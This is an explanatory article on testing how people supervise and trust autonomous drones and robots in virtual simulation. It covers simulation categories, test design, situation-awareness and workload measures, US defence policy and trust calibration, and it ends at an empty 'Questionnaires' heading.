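# Testing How People Work with Autonomous Systems in Virtual Simulation

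## What a virtual test is

In a virtual test, real people operate simulated systems. Engineers and psychologists use these tests to find out how people work with autonomy, meaning software that chooses and carries out actions for a vehicle, robot or other system without continuous human control. The operator is the person who commands, supervises or works alongside the autonomy. Typically the operator sits at a console or in a mock-up cab while a computer simulates the vehicle and its surroundings. The experimenters record what the operator does when the software performs well, when it performs badly and when it hands back control.

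In a virtual test, a drone can crash without hurting anyone, forty people in a row can face the same emergency, and testing can begin before anyone has built the aircraft. But it is hard to know what to measure, and whether people behave in the simulator as they would outside it. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends virtual testing alongside other methods, but says the Department's models and measures of human-autonomy teaming are "not yet comprehensive or mature".

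### Real people, real systems

Simulation specialists classify simulations by whether the people are real and whether the systems are real. The Department of Defense's *DoD 5000.59-M* (1998), a glossary of modelling and simulation terms, gives the standard definitions. In a live simulation, real people operate real systems. In a virtual simulation, real people operate simulated systems, and in a constructive simulation, simulated people operate simulated systems.

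Suppose an air force wants to know whether a fighter pilot can direct an autonomous drone that scouts ahead and picks its own route. In a live test, the pilot flies a real aircraft alongside a real drone and sends it orders over a real radio link, and only the enemy is pretend. In a virtual test, the same pilot sits in a cockpit simulator, and the drone exists only as a computer model. In a constructive simulation, a simulated operator (a model, a script or an AI agent) replaces the pilot and issues the orders, and the computer works out what happens next.

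Under the Department's definition, people can make inputs to a constructive simulation, but they do not take part in determining its outcomes. If an analyst enters the drone's starting position and a rule for when the pilot recalls it, and then starts the simulation, it is still constructive rather than virtual.

In a virtual simulation, by contrast, the person has a central role. The glossary lists three kinds of skill they may use: motor control, such as flying an airplane; decisions, such as when to commit weapons; and communication within a command team. Directing a drone mostly takes decision and communication skills, so the designers of such a test may care more about what the pilot's displays show, and when, than about how the control stick feels.

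Live and virtual simulations also have to run in real time because a human is making decisions, whereas a constructive simulation can run faster or slower, as Loper and Sitterle (2023) point out in *Evolving LVC to Include Evaluation of Human-AI Teaming Dynamics*, a paper from the Georgia Tech Research Institute. They report that the self-driving car company Waymo logged 3 million miles on public streets in 2016 and 2.5 billion in simulation. No test with people in it could run at that scale. A forty-minute mission takes a pilot forty minutes in the simulator, and the pilot will not fly it the same way twice. Experimenters therefore need many pilots, or many runs, before they can tell the effect of the drone's behaviour from ordinary human variation.

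### Where the scheme came from

The scheme grew out of military training. In 1991 Paul Gorman, a retired US Army general, presented a paper to the Society for Computer Simulation. As Loper and Sitterle recount, Gorman argued that most military training could benefit from "tactical engagement simulation" in any of three forms: constructive, virtual and "subsistent", which was later called "live". He also argued that trainers should ideally use all three together.

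Gorman then served on a task force of the Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the Secretary of Defense independent advice. The task force's December 1992 briefing was published the next month as *Impact of Advanced Distributed Simulation on Readiness, Training and Prototyping* (1993). Under the heading "Everything is simulation except combat", the report explained the categories mostly by example. Large field exercises such as the Air Force's Red Flag were live, and wargames and analytical models were constructive. Aircraft simulators were virtual, as was SIMNET, a network of simulators whose crews fought one another on a synthetic battlefield. On this view, even an exercise with thousands of troops and real tanks is a simulation because it is not combat.

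The task force was most interested in joining the three methods together. In May 1992 Gorman had led a demonstration for the Senate Armed Services Committee in which simulators in the hearing room, including an F-16 and an attack helicopter, shared a computer-generated piece of California with a helicopter simulator in Alabama and a platoon of tank simulators at Fort Knox. One of the simulators represented LOSAT, an anti-tank weapon that existed only as partly developed components. Virtual simulation is useful for testing as well as training because crews can try out a system that nobody has built yet, and their difficulties with it can still change the design.

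The Department of Defense has since applied the scheme to autonomous systems. Its manual *DoDM 5000.101* (2024) sets out procedures for the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. In *Integrating Human-AI Teaming into Modeling and Simulation*, Holland, Whitaker and colleagues (2025) quote a passage of the manual that includes live, virtual and constructive technology as a way "to support and augment human-machine teaming".

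### The unnamed fourth cell

Two yes-or-no questions give four combinations, but the scheme names only three. The missing one is simulated people operating real systems. Loper and Sitterle write that there were no examples of it when the scheme took shape in 1991, and that people now sometimes call it "autonomy". The Department of Defense's 1998 glossary already lists the gap as a defect of the scheme, with "smart vehicles" as the example, and attributes the point to the department's *Modeling and Simulation (M&S) Master Plan* (1995).

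Both Georgia Tech papers illustrate the fourth cell with the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which an AI flew a simulated F-16 against an Air Force pilot in a virtual-reality simulator. The example does not fit because the contest involved no real aircraft, and a real pilot operating a simulated aircraft is the textbook case of a virtual simulation. Better examples would be a drone that flies itself over a test range with nobody at the controls, or a self-driving car on a public street with no safety driver.

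It is also odd to describe such a drone as a simulated person operating a real system. Loper and Sitterle explain that "simulated people" here means autonomous systems that perform a specific role a person used to perform. But the drone's software is the product the air force is buying, not an imitation of a pilot, and it may fly quite unlike any human without being worse for it. A simulated operator in a constructive simulation, however, is useful only to the extent that it behaves as a person would. Using one label for both confuses the system under test with the stand-in for the person who will have to work with it.

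### Where the autonomy belongs

The same confusion appears inside an ordinary virtual test. The pilot is in the cockpit simulator again, and the drone counts as a simulated system because its airframe, engine, sensors and radio are all models. But the software that picks its route may be the exact software that the air force will load into the real drone, or a short script that a researcher wrote the week before. The old scheme uses one name for both tests, although they support different conclusions.

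Loper and Sitterle propose an extension that codes the AI separately. It gives each simulation three values, for people, conventional systems and AI, in that order. A 1 means real, a 0 means simulated and a 10 means not present. Holland and colleagues restate the scheme two years later.

| Kind of simulation | Without adaptive AI | With adaptive AI |
|---|---|---|
| Live: real people, real systems | (1, 1, 10) | (1, 1, 1) |
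| Virtual: real people, simulated systems | (1, 0, 10) | (1, 0, 1) |
| Constructive: simulated people, simulated systems | (0, 0, 10) | (0, 0, 1) |
| "Autonomy": simulated people, real systems | (0, 1, 10) | (0, 1, 1) |

A virtual test with AI is therefore written (1, 0, 1), for a real pilot, a simulated drone and the real route-planning software. If a script replaces the pilot, the test becomes (0, 0, 1), a constructive simulation that still runs the real software. The notation makes it easy to see that the two tests use the same software and differ only in whether the pilot is real.

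Loper and Sitterle, however, reserve the third value for AI that keeps learning or adapting. In their view, narrow AI, whose code and parameters stay fixed after training, behaves like any other automated engineering system, so they leave it in the conventional scheme. A drone with a neural network that no longer learns would receive a 10, "not present", even if that network decided every turn of the flight. This seems the wrong place to draw the line for questions about trust and control, because a pilot can depend too much on a fixed algorithm as easily as on a learning one. It would be more useful for the third value to cover whatever autonomy is under test, with a separate record of whether it keeps learning. The separate record matters because, as Loper and Sitterle note, a learning system may behave differently from one time to another, so pilots' experience with the tested version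 may be a poor guide to the version later in service.

A 0 never appears in the third place. Loper and Sitterle argue that because AI is software, a tester can simply use a copy of it. They concede that someone could build a less faithful version, but argue that it would probably not reflect the true system's performance. Holland and colleagues say without qualification that lower-fidelity AI cannot accurately represent true performance, and that the literature does not support a distinction between "real" and "not real" AI.

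This is good advice for a tester who has the finished software and wants to know how well it performs, but other tests use a stand-in for the autonomy. For example, experimenters may want to know how quickly pilots stop relying on the drone after it mistakes a truck for a missile launcher. The real software might make that mistake once in several hundred sightings, or not at all during the test, whereas a script can make it in the twelfth minute of every pilot's mission. In other cases the software does not exist yet, much as LOSAT did not exist as a complete weapon in 1992. Experimenters can also hide a colleague in the next room to play the part of the autonomy. The natural code for all these tests would be (1, 0, 0), which the extended scheme leaves out.

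The omission matters because tests with a scripted drone and tests with the real software show different things. With a script, experimenters can learn how pilots respond to a particular error at a particular moment, and they can be fairly sure that the error caused the response because everything else stayed the same. They don't learn how often the real drone will err or whether its errors will resemble the scripted ones. Running the real software can expose failures that nobody thought to script, but its inputs still come from simulated sensors. An image-recognition program that finds every truck in clean computer graphics may well miss one in dust and low sun, and a pilot who learned to trust it in the simulator would then trust it too much.

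### Categories with soft edges

The Department of Defense glossary that defines the three categories also gives the main objection to them. It describes the classification as "problematic" because "there is no clear division between these categories". Human participation and the realism of the equipment can both vary by any degree. The department's Master Plan had earlier listed these two as separate dimensions of a simulation, along with others such as level of detail and handling of time.

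Many tests are hard to classify. A drone operator may use the service's real ground station to control an aircraft that exists only in software. A pilot may fly a real jet against computer-generated enemies on the cockpit display. A commander may intervene only twice in an eight-hour wargame, and one of those interventions may decide the outcome. The Department calls a deliberate combination of live, virtual and constructive parts a "hybrid simulation", but this does not settle how to classify the ground station, where the mixture is within a single operator's equipment. *Live Virtual Constructive (LVC) Considerations*, a teaching note from the US Naval Postgraduate School, warns students that the definitions vary widely and are still changing.

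The categories are still useful because it is usually clear whether a real person made the decisions, and that distinction matters most for studying trust and control. But the label "virtual" doesn't indicate fidelity, which is how closely a simulation reproduces the equipment, surroundings and task it stands for. A desktop game played with a joystick is virtual, and so is a full cockpit on a moving platform. To judge how far to believe the results, a reader needs to know which parts of the task were real, which were simulated, and how well they were simulated.

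### Senses of "human-in-the-loop"

Writers on simulation often call virtual tests "human-in-the-loop" tests. The phrase has at least two other common meanings, so readers can misunderstand it when the system under test is a weapon or contains machine learning.

The Department of Defense defines a human-in-the-loop model in simulation as one that requires human interaction. The course of events depends on what a real person does while the simulation runs. In machine learning, the phrase means that people help train a model by labeling examples or correcting its outputs. Those people may never operate or even see the finished system.

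In weapons policy, the phrase describes how much authority a human keeps over the use of force. In a 2012 report for Human Rights Watch, Bonnie Docherty distinguished weapons with a human in the loop, where a person must initiate the action, from weapons with a human on the loop, where a person can abort it. Weapons with a human out of the loop involve no human action.

The weapon and the simulation in a single test can fall under different headings. For example, a simulated air-defence system that fires on its own unless the operator stops it within ten seconds has a human *on* the loop. But a test in which real officers sit at its console is a human-in-the-loop simulation, even if they only watch. From here on, "human-in-the-loop" has only its simulation sense.

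### Control, trust and reliance

The operator of an autonomous drone sets goals, monitors progress and intervenes when necessary instead of flying the drone directly. This is called supervisory control, and one person may supervise several vehicles this way. A takeover occurs when the operator resumes control from the autonomy, either after a prompt from the software or because the operator expects a problem.

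Loper and Sitterle distinguish agency from autonomy. Agency is the capacity to act, often towards objectives that someone else has set, while autonomy in the full sense is freedom from external control or influence. In their terms, a drone that chooses its own route to meet the pilot's goals has agency but only limited autonomy. Most researchers who study operators use "autonomous" more loosely, for any system that acts without continuous human control. That sense is needed here because the interesting problems arise where people and software share control.

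Trust is the operator's willingness to depend on the autonomy when the outcome is uncertain and something is at stake. Reliance is observable behavior, in which the operator lets the autonomy act or follows its advice. Loper and Sitterle include reliance in their definition of trust, which is placing oneself in a vulnerable position by giving responsibility to another entity and relying on it. For testing, it is better to separate the two because either can occur without the other. An overloaded pilot may leave the drone alone only because there is no time to check it. Another may trust the drone completely and still check its route every minute because regulations require it. Recording only the pilots' actions would therefore give a wrong picture of how much each one trusts the drone.

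Loper and Sitterle also distinguish trust from confidence, which is the belief that events will go as expected. They observe that confidence can come from control as well as from trust. A pilot who can recall the drone at any moment may feel confident without trusting it much. Experimenters who let every participant override the system instantly and without penalty may therefore see relaxed operators and wrongly credit the software for their calm.

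Designers want pilots to have calibrated trust, which matches how well the autonomy performs in the situation at hand, rather than as much trust as possible. A pilot with calibrated trust depends on the drone in clear weather, where its sensors work well, and watches it closely in fog. In a simulator, experimenters can vary the fog and the drone's error rate as they please, but the stakes are much harder to reproduce. A pilot who wrongly trusts a simulated drone loses only a simulated aircraft, and it is an open question how closely a pilot's willingness to depend on a machine under those conditions resembles their willingness when lives are at risk.

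## How a virtual test is built and run

The US Air Force Academy in Colorado has a simulator much like the one in the pilot-and-drone example. The participant, usually a cadet, sits in front of three 72-inch monitors and a fourth screen that serves as the instrument panel, and flies with a copy of the F-35 fighter's stick and throttle. Three simulated autonomous F-16s fly alongside. The mission is to destroy a group of surface-to-air missile sites. A participant who attacks every site alone will probably fail, so the participant has to decide how much of the attack to hand over to the F-16s.

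### The parts of the simulator

The operator's station is everything the participant sees, hears or touches. At the Academy, it includes a sheet of paper listing the target names, the F-16 call signs and the wording of the radio calls, modeled on the notes pilots strap to one knee.

A scenario engine keeps track of the simulated world, including the position of every aircraft, the weather and the number of missiles left. It also triggers events on schedule, such as an enemy fighter appearing in the ninth minute. Laboratories often build it from a commercial game engine, the software used to make video games. *RealTHASC* (2023) describes a Cornell University facility that uses Unreal Engine. Experimenters there can program the fog, the time of day and the brightness, and set a test in a city street or on the seabed.

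The autonomy software has to receive observations from the simulated world, and its actions have to change what happens there next. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* that testers of spacecraft software often feed it pre-recorded data instead. Such a test shows that the code runs on the flight computer, but not where its decisions would take the vehicle. A recording would be even less useful in a test with a person, because a pilot who recalled the drone would see it keep flying as recorded.

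Simulated sensors supply the observations. Cornell's simulated sonar starts with a computer-generated image of the seabed from a downward-facing camera, lit from one side so that objects cast shadows like those in a sonar image. A program then turns the image grey and adds noise. Some experimenters skip the sensors and let the drone's software read vehicle positions directly from the scenario engine. This is quicker to build, but recognition errors, such as classifying a truck as a missile launcher, then occur only if someone programs them in.

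Orders and pictures also travel over a radio data link, which delays them. The simulator's own delay should be as short as possible, but the link delay is part of the task and should match the real one, which can exceed a second for a drone under satellite control. Without the link delay, steering the drone by hand will feel easier than it would in service, so pilots may take over more often.

The experimenter usually has a separate console to start and stop the run, trigger events and play the other voices on the radio. The Academy's researchers raise the workload by adding radio traffic or enemy aircraft. An experimenter who speaks more slowly to a struggling pilot will spoil the comparison, so scripting the calls is safer.

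Finally, a log records what happened and when, which is one of the main advantages over a field trial. The Automotive Research Center's *Virtual Experimentation for Soldier Evaluation of Autonomous and Non-Autonomous Technologies* describes an Oakland University project with the US Army to test soldiers and robots together in multi-player game environments. A single engagement can involve 80 to 100 soldiers over about five kilometres, and researchers on a real range cannot watch every exchange between a soldier and a robot.

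The log should also cover the autonomous software's internal processing. In its 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense recommends "cognitive instrumentation", which means recording what the software perceived, how it evaluated its options and what it planned. Engineers want these data to tell a coding error from a bad sensor, and psychologists need them to judge the operator's decisions. Suppose a pilot takes control two seconds before the drone would have turned away from a hillside. Without the drone's plan in the log, nobody can tell whether the pilot prevented a crash or interrupted a correct manoeuvre.

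### One cycle from command to display

The parts work together in a loop that repeats throughout the run. One of the Cornell demonstrations shows the loop in a simple form, with a person directing a wheeled robot by gestures:

1. The person, in a virtual-reality headset and with a controller in each hand, makes the gesture for "left". Software works out the pose of the whole body from the headset and the two controllers, and a computer-generated figure copies it after an average delay of 10 milliseconds.
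2. The robot's simulated camera produces an image of the figure, and a pose-recognition program identifies the gesture.
3. The robot's planner sets a destination half a metre to the left. The control software turns the robot, drives it there and turns it back to face the person.
4. The scenario engine updates the robot's position, and the headset shows the robot in its new place. The person can then give the next command.

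The researchers ran this loop with two virtual robots side by side. One existed only in software. The other copied every movement of a real robot on the laboratory floor, which ten cameras tracked 120 times a second. According to *RealTHASC*, about 20 milliseconds passed between sending a destination and detecting the robot's response. Both robots obeyed all ten gestures. The purely simulated robot kept to the ideal path, but the other strayed from it because the real robot's wheels slipped and rubbed. An operator who had practised only with the purely simulated robot would expect more precision than the real one can deliver.

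The demonstration showed that the equipment worked, but the researchers did not measure trust or workload. Ten correct responses to three distinct gestures are also weak evidence of how often the robot would misread a tired or hurried person.

### Training before the trial

Participants need some training, or the experimenters will mostly measure their unfamiliarity with the controls. At the Academy, everyone first flies a familiarisation mission, in which they learn the controls, practise radio calls and give orders to the F-16s. They then fly two test missions.

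But training also shapes trust. In a test by the Academy's researchers, participants sat in the driver's seat of a real Tesla while it parked itself. At first they intervened in more than half of the trials, but the rate fell steeply as they gained experience. In a follow-up study, drivers who had watched a demonstration intervened significantly less often than drivers of the same car who had only heard a description.

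The same would apply in a simulator. If the practice mission shows the drone at its best, pilots will start the trial trusting it more than may be warranted. If the instructor mentions that the drone sometimes confuses trucks with launchers, pilots will watch for that mistake. Experimenters cannot avoid influencing participants, but they can give everyone the same instructions, publish the wording and make the practice resemble the training real operators would receive.

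### Planted failures

If the drone never fails, an operator who trusts it blindly will look just like one who has judged it correctly. Experimenters therefore build failures into the test, such as a misidentified target, a frozen sensor or a cut data link.

Experimenters usually plant failures far more often than real ones occur. Suppose a drone's real software misidentifies one vehicle in 300, and each mission contains 20 vehicles. A pilot would then meet an error about once in 15 missions. Planting one error in every mission makes errors fifteen times as frequent, and pilots who notice will check the drone's work more than they would in service. Planting fewer errors brings the rate closer to reality, but most sessions will then contain no errors to analyse.

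Surprise is also hard to repeat, because a pilot who has seen one failure will expect another. A study of how people react when a reliable drone suddenly fails therefore gets only one useful observation from each pilot, however many failures that pilot sees.

Experimenters also have to choose which failures to introduce, and a formal hazard analysis can help. The Department of Defense guidebook describes a team of experts who used one before flight tests of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had already passed the required safety reviews, but the team found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. Some of the procedures for passing control between the human and the autonomy were ambiguous, and a manoeuvre meant to make the handover safe might not have been safe. A virtual test could stage such a handover before anyone tried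 it in the air.

### Comparison within or between participants

Suppose experimenters want to know whether pilots take over less often when the display shows the drone's planned route. They can give one group a display with the route and another group one without it (a between-participants comparison), or have every pilot fly with both displays (a within-participants comparison).

If a separate group of pilots uses each display, the groups have to be large, because some pilots take over at the slightest doubt and others hardly ever do. If every pilot uses both displays, fewer are needed, because each pilot's results on one display can be compared with their own results on the other. The order then matters, because by the second mission the pilots have had more practice, may be tired and may have guessed the purpose of the study.

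Practice can distort a comparison of two displays if every pilot uses them in the same order. Suppose pilots take over ten times in a first mission with the plain display, practice alone removes two takeovers from the second mission, and the new display removes one. If everyone flies with the plain display first, the count falls from ten to seven, and the new display seems to prevent three takeovers instead of one. The usual remedy is to reverse the order for half of the pilots. They would take over nine times with the new display and then eight times with the plain one. Across both groups, the averages are nine for the plain display and eight for the new one, which gives the correct difference of one.

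This remedy works only if the first mission has the same effect on the second whichever display comes first. Effects on trust often depend on the order. A pilot who sees the drone fail under the plain display may distrust it for the rest of the day, while one who could see the failure coming on the new display may forgive it. When a test depends on a surprising failure, separate groups are usually better, even though they require more participants.

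### Novices or professionals

Much of the research relies on students because they are available and cheap to recruit. These novices can show how people in general respond to an alarm or a delay. But they have little skill to draw on when the workload rises, and they may depend on a drone only because they cannot do its job themselves.

Professional operators bring realistic habits and know what a mission demands. But some of their habits come from older equipment, and usually too few of them are available for a large experiment. An entirely new system may have no professionals, since nobody has operated it yet. The Department of Defense lists this lack of experienced operators among the obstacles to designing and testing human-autonomy teams.

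Using the Academy's cadets as participants is a compromise because they are not yet pilots. But many of them will later use such systems, and experienced Air Force pilots help write the scenarios. The researchers rely on the cadets' competitiveness to make them take the mission seriously, since most of the studies offer no real reward for doing well.

### A hidden human in place of the autonomy

In what researchers call a Wizard of Oz test, a hidden colleague plays the part of the autonomous system while participants believe they are working with software. The name comes from the story in which the wizard turns out to be a man behind a curtain.

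The Academy has used the method with Overcooked 2, a video game in which players chop, cook and wash up together in a chaotic kitchen to fill orders before time runs out. In the harder levels, no player can reach all the ingredients alone. The researchers can tell a participant that their partner is an AI when it is really a person. They then count how often the participant gives instructions and asks for help, and compare this with how people talk to a partner they know is human.

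A human wizard may be too capable. People can understand a half-finished sentence, notice that a teammate is flustered and make sensible guesses about what that teammate wants, so participants may come to trust an "AI" with abilities that the eventual product will lack. The wizard may also respond too slowly, tire by the fifth session or behave differently with participants they like. Experimenters can reduce these problems by giving the wizard a written set of permitted responses and a screen that shows only what the software's sensors would detect. Afterwards, they should ask participants whether they suspected that a person was controlling the AI, and then tell them the truth.

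Language models can now handle the conversational part of the role in many tests, so there is less reason to use a hidden human than when the Academy set up its kitchen. A hidden human is still useful when experimenters need a specific ability that current software lacks, or need the system to fail in a specific way.

### Which kind of fidelity matters

A simulator can be faithful in its equipment, its surroundings or its task without being faithful in all three. The Academy's flight simulator has convincing controls and large screens, but eight cadets flew recklessly in it during an early, unpublished trial. They flew too low or too high, chased missile sites aggressively, performed needless manoeuvres and relied on themselves more than on the F-16s. They acknowledged taking these risks, which had no real consequences.

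The researchers gave the cadets more of a pilot's ordinary duties rather than a better cockpit. The cadets now had to hold an altitude, stay within speed limits and deal with enemy aircraft. In later trials, also unpublished, the risky behaviour became less frequent. The numbers are small, but the result makes sense, because a participant with nothing to do except attack missile sites has little reason to fly carefully or to share the work.

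The question a test is meant to answer should decide which parts of the simulation get the most effort. If the question is whether a pilot can read a warning in a vibrating cockpit, the equipment has to be realistic, including the vibration. If it is whether the drone's image-recognition software will mislead the pilot in dust and low sun, the simulated surroundings have to produce realistic camera images. Testing whether a busy pilot will still check the drone requires a realistic amount of other work, but fairly plain graphics may be good enough. Although the kitchen game looks nothing like a battlefield, it makes people divide up work and talk under time pressure, which is what the researchers wanted to observe.

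Fear is harder to create in a simulator. The Academy used a real car for its parking studies partly because its flight simulator could not put anyone at risk.

### Measuring situation awareness with SAGAT

Researchers can't tell what a pilot knew from the log of the pilot's actions alone. A pilot may leave the drone alone because they understand its plan or because they have forgotten about it. Researchers therefore also measure situation awareness, usually at three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next.

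The best-known method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, which the American engineer Mica Endsley introduced in the late 1980s. The experimenter freezes the scenario and blanks the screens at moments the pilot cannot predict. The pilot answers a few questions from memory before the scenario resumes. Afterwards, the experimenter checks the answers against the log.

For the pilot and the drone, one freeze might include six questions:

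- Perception: where is the drone on this map (within two kilometres), and how much fuel does it have (within ten percentage points)?
- Understanding: which of the vehicles it has found most threatens the mission, and does it have enough fuel to search the second valley?
- Prediction: which site will it visit next, and will it lose its radio link in the next two minutes?

With three freezes there are 18 answers, six at each level. One pilot might get all six perception questions right, four of the questions about understanding and one about prediction. Another might get three, four and four. Both would score 11 out of 18, or 61 per cent, but they have different problems. The first pilot knows where the drone is but not what it will do, and might benefit from a display of its planned route. The second may not be looking at the drone often enough. It is therefore better to report a score for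 each level, or even for each question. Guessing also affects the scores, since a pilot who knows nothing will get half of the yes-or-no questions right on average.

Critics of the method point out that it tests memory. A pilot who can find the fuel level at a glance does not need to remember it, and may work well despite failing the question. Pilots can also tell from the questions what the experimenter cares about, so they may start to memorise fuel levels after the first freeze. The interruptions may also change the task. Endsley found no measurable effect on performance in simulated air combat, but the concern is greater for supervisory control, where the main danger is often boredom. A freeze will restore the attention of a pilot who has drifted off while watching a drone that never seems to need help.

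The Academy's researchers want participants to stay absorbed in the mission, so they record eye movements, brain activity and flight data instead of interrupting them. Eye tracking shows where a pilot looked, but a pilot can look at a fuel gauge and not take in the number.

### Measuring workload with NASA-TLX

Researchers usually measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a mission, the pilot rates six aspects of it from 0 to 100. In the original version, the pilot then picks, from each of the 15 possible pairs of aspects, the one that contributed more to the workload. An aspect's weight is the number of times the pilot picks it.

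| Aspect | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Performance (0 = perfect, 100 = failure) | 40 | 3 | 120 |
| Effort | 60 | 2 | 120 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Total | 310 | 15 | 970 |

The weighted score is 970 divided by 15, or 64.7. Many researchers skip the paired comparisons and take the plain average of the six ratings, which here is 310 divided by 6, or 51.7. The plain average is lower mainly because it counts physical demand as much as the other ratings, though someone sitting in a chair experiences very little of it. Either method is acceptable, but readers cannot compare scores from one with scores from the other.

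The questionnaire is quick and cheap, and it does not interrupt the mission. Its main weakness is that the pilot has to give one set of ratings for the whole mission, from memory. A mission with 35 quiet minutes and five frantic ones may get the same moderate score as one with 40 steady minutes, although the pilot is likely to miss a warning only in the first. People also use the scale differently, and there is no agreed score above which workload is dangerous. Some participants fill in the performance scale backwards because a low number on it means success.

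A lower workload score is not always an improvement. If the drone does everything without explaining its actions, the pilot will report little workload but may also have little idea of what is going on. It is therefore useful to measure workload alongside situation awareness and trust, which has its own questionnaires.

### What US defence rules ask for

Official guidance supports this kind of testing but leaves most of the design to the testers. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, in force since 9 December 2024, requires operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems to use methods from the study of human-machine teams, including "quantitative cognitive and physiological assessments of human operators". Test plans must also include simulation, including for rare or dangerous conditions.

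According to the manual, testers should evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves the conditions it was designed for, and whether they notice unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm. These are good questions for a virtual test with planted failures. The manual does not specify SAGAT, NASA-TLX or any other measure, though, and its entry for workload concerns "how much work the system can handle" rather than the strain on the operator.

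The rules for checking the simulator have a similar gap. The Department of Defense tells testers to concentrate on how faithfully the simulator represents the system's performance and the environment. A simulator could represent both well, and cadets might still fly too low in it because nothing is at stake. To draw conclusions about operators, testers would also need evidence that people behave in the simulator roughly as they do on the job.

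The manual also excludes reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, as well as generative AI and "other advanced types of AI", until test procedures for them mature. This broad exclusion covers the kind of software that flew the simulated F-16 in the AlphaDogfight Trials, and any drone that a pilot directs through a language model. It still appears to be in place, since the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists policy changes as late as April 2026 and shows no sign of a revision to the manual.

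The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook offers more practical, non-binding advice. It suggests starting mostly with constructive simulation and adding virtual and live parts as the system matures. It recommends tests with people to assess workload and improve the displays, and warns that simulators can be expensive, hard to connect and unrealistic. The checks it recommends depend on the operator's role. If the software only makes recommendations, testers should check that the display conveys them well enough for the operator to make an informed decision. If the software acts on its own under supervision, they should check that it detects anomalies and alerts the operator, and that the operator responds effectively.

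The guidebook acknowledges that measures of human-autonomy teaming are immature because they rely on one-off test cases and do not show how well a human and a machine work as partners. Reaction time and accuracy may miss much of what matters in a complex mission, and surveys of users' opinions are not enough. The recommended methods also assume that human responses are predictable and carry over from one setting to another, which may not be true under stress.

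SAGAT and NASA-TLX each measure one person at a time, but a measure of the team would have to cover the drone as well. One modest step would be to compare the pilot's answer to "which site will it visit next?" with the plan in the drone's log at that moment, and with what the drone eventually did. A mismatch with the plan would show that the two were not working from the same plan, even if the drone later changed course and made the pilot's answer look right.

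Weapons are subject to a further policy, Directive 3000.09, which dates from November 2012. The current version is from January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Those who authorise or operate such weapons must also do so with appropriate care and in line with the law of war, as Garamone (2023) reported for the department in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*.

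A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to this policy within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* noted that the update was still pending in late July.

Lawyers and commanders decide what counts as "appropriate", but a virtual test can supply some of the facts they need. With the simulated air-defence system that fires unless the operator stops it within ten seconds, experimenters can put officers at the console, have the system target an airliner by mistake and count how many officers stop it in time. They can also freeze the scenario just before the deadline and ask the officers what they think the target is. If most of them don't know, they have little chance to exercise judgement in ten seconds,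 even if they can press the button in time.

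## How trust in the autonomy is measured

The simulator's log records a pilot's reliance on the drone, but no instrument directly records trust, which is an attitude. Both differ from the drone's trustworthiness, which is how far a pilot would be right to depend on it.

In its test framework, the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon's testers, lists trust with the operator's judgements and attitudes, and reliance with the operator's decision-making (Wojton, Vickers and colleagues, 2021, *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation*). Trustworthiness is harder to pin down because, as Razin and Alexander (2024) point out in *Developing AI Trust*, it depends on the user's goals, the surroundings and the level of risk. A drone may deserve trust when it photographs a bridge in daylight but not when it looks for missile launchers in fog.

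Some testers use "trustworthiness" in a different sense. In *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, Pomales and Charnetzki (2025) propose that test leads score it with checklists, which include whether end users helped develop the requirements. The score may help in planning tests, but it describes how developers built the drone. To judge whether a pilot's trust is justified, an experimenter needs to know how often the drone is right in fog.

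### Lee and See's account of calibrated trust

Much of the vocabulary comes from Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004). They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In their account, beliefs about the automation shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the automation, and the intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. A pilot may trust the drone's route planner and mean to use it, but have no time to switch it on. "Willingness to depend", the definition used so far, is a little closer to an intention than Lee and See's definition is.

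Poor calibration includes both overtrust, which can lead people to rely on automation when they should not (misuse), and distrust, which can lead them to reject automation that would have helped (disuse).

Lee and See add two properties, because trust can be right on average and still mislead in particular conditions. Resolution is how much a person's trust changes when the system's capability changes. Suppose a drone identifies 95 per cent of vehicles correctly in clear air and 60 per cent in fog, but a pilot expects 85 and 75 per cent. If the weather is clear half the time, the pilot expects 80 per cent on average and the true average is 77.5, so the pilot's trust looks well calibrated. But the pilot's trust falls by only 10 points in fog, while the drone's capability falls by 35, so the pilot will check too much in clear air and too little in fog.

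Specificity is whether a person trusts the right part of the system at the right time. With high functional specificity, a pilot trusts the drone's navigation without also trusting its target recognition. With high temporal specificity, the pilot's trust falls when fog comes in and recovers when it lifts.

Lee and See also describe three kinds of information that people base trust on: performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A pilot may have seen the drone find 19 of 20 launchers, may understand that it recognises them by their outline, and may know that its designers meant it for open desert. Only the last two would give the pilot a reason to expect worse performance over a town.

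Razin and Alexander cite the US Army's Patriot air-defence system as a case of overtrust. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. The operators had the time and the means to examine the tracks and stop both engagements, but they had been trained to trust the system. Tests before the war had included hundreds of simulated aircraft trajectories, but the war involved tens of thousands of friendly flights, many with features that no test had covered.

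### Questionnaires

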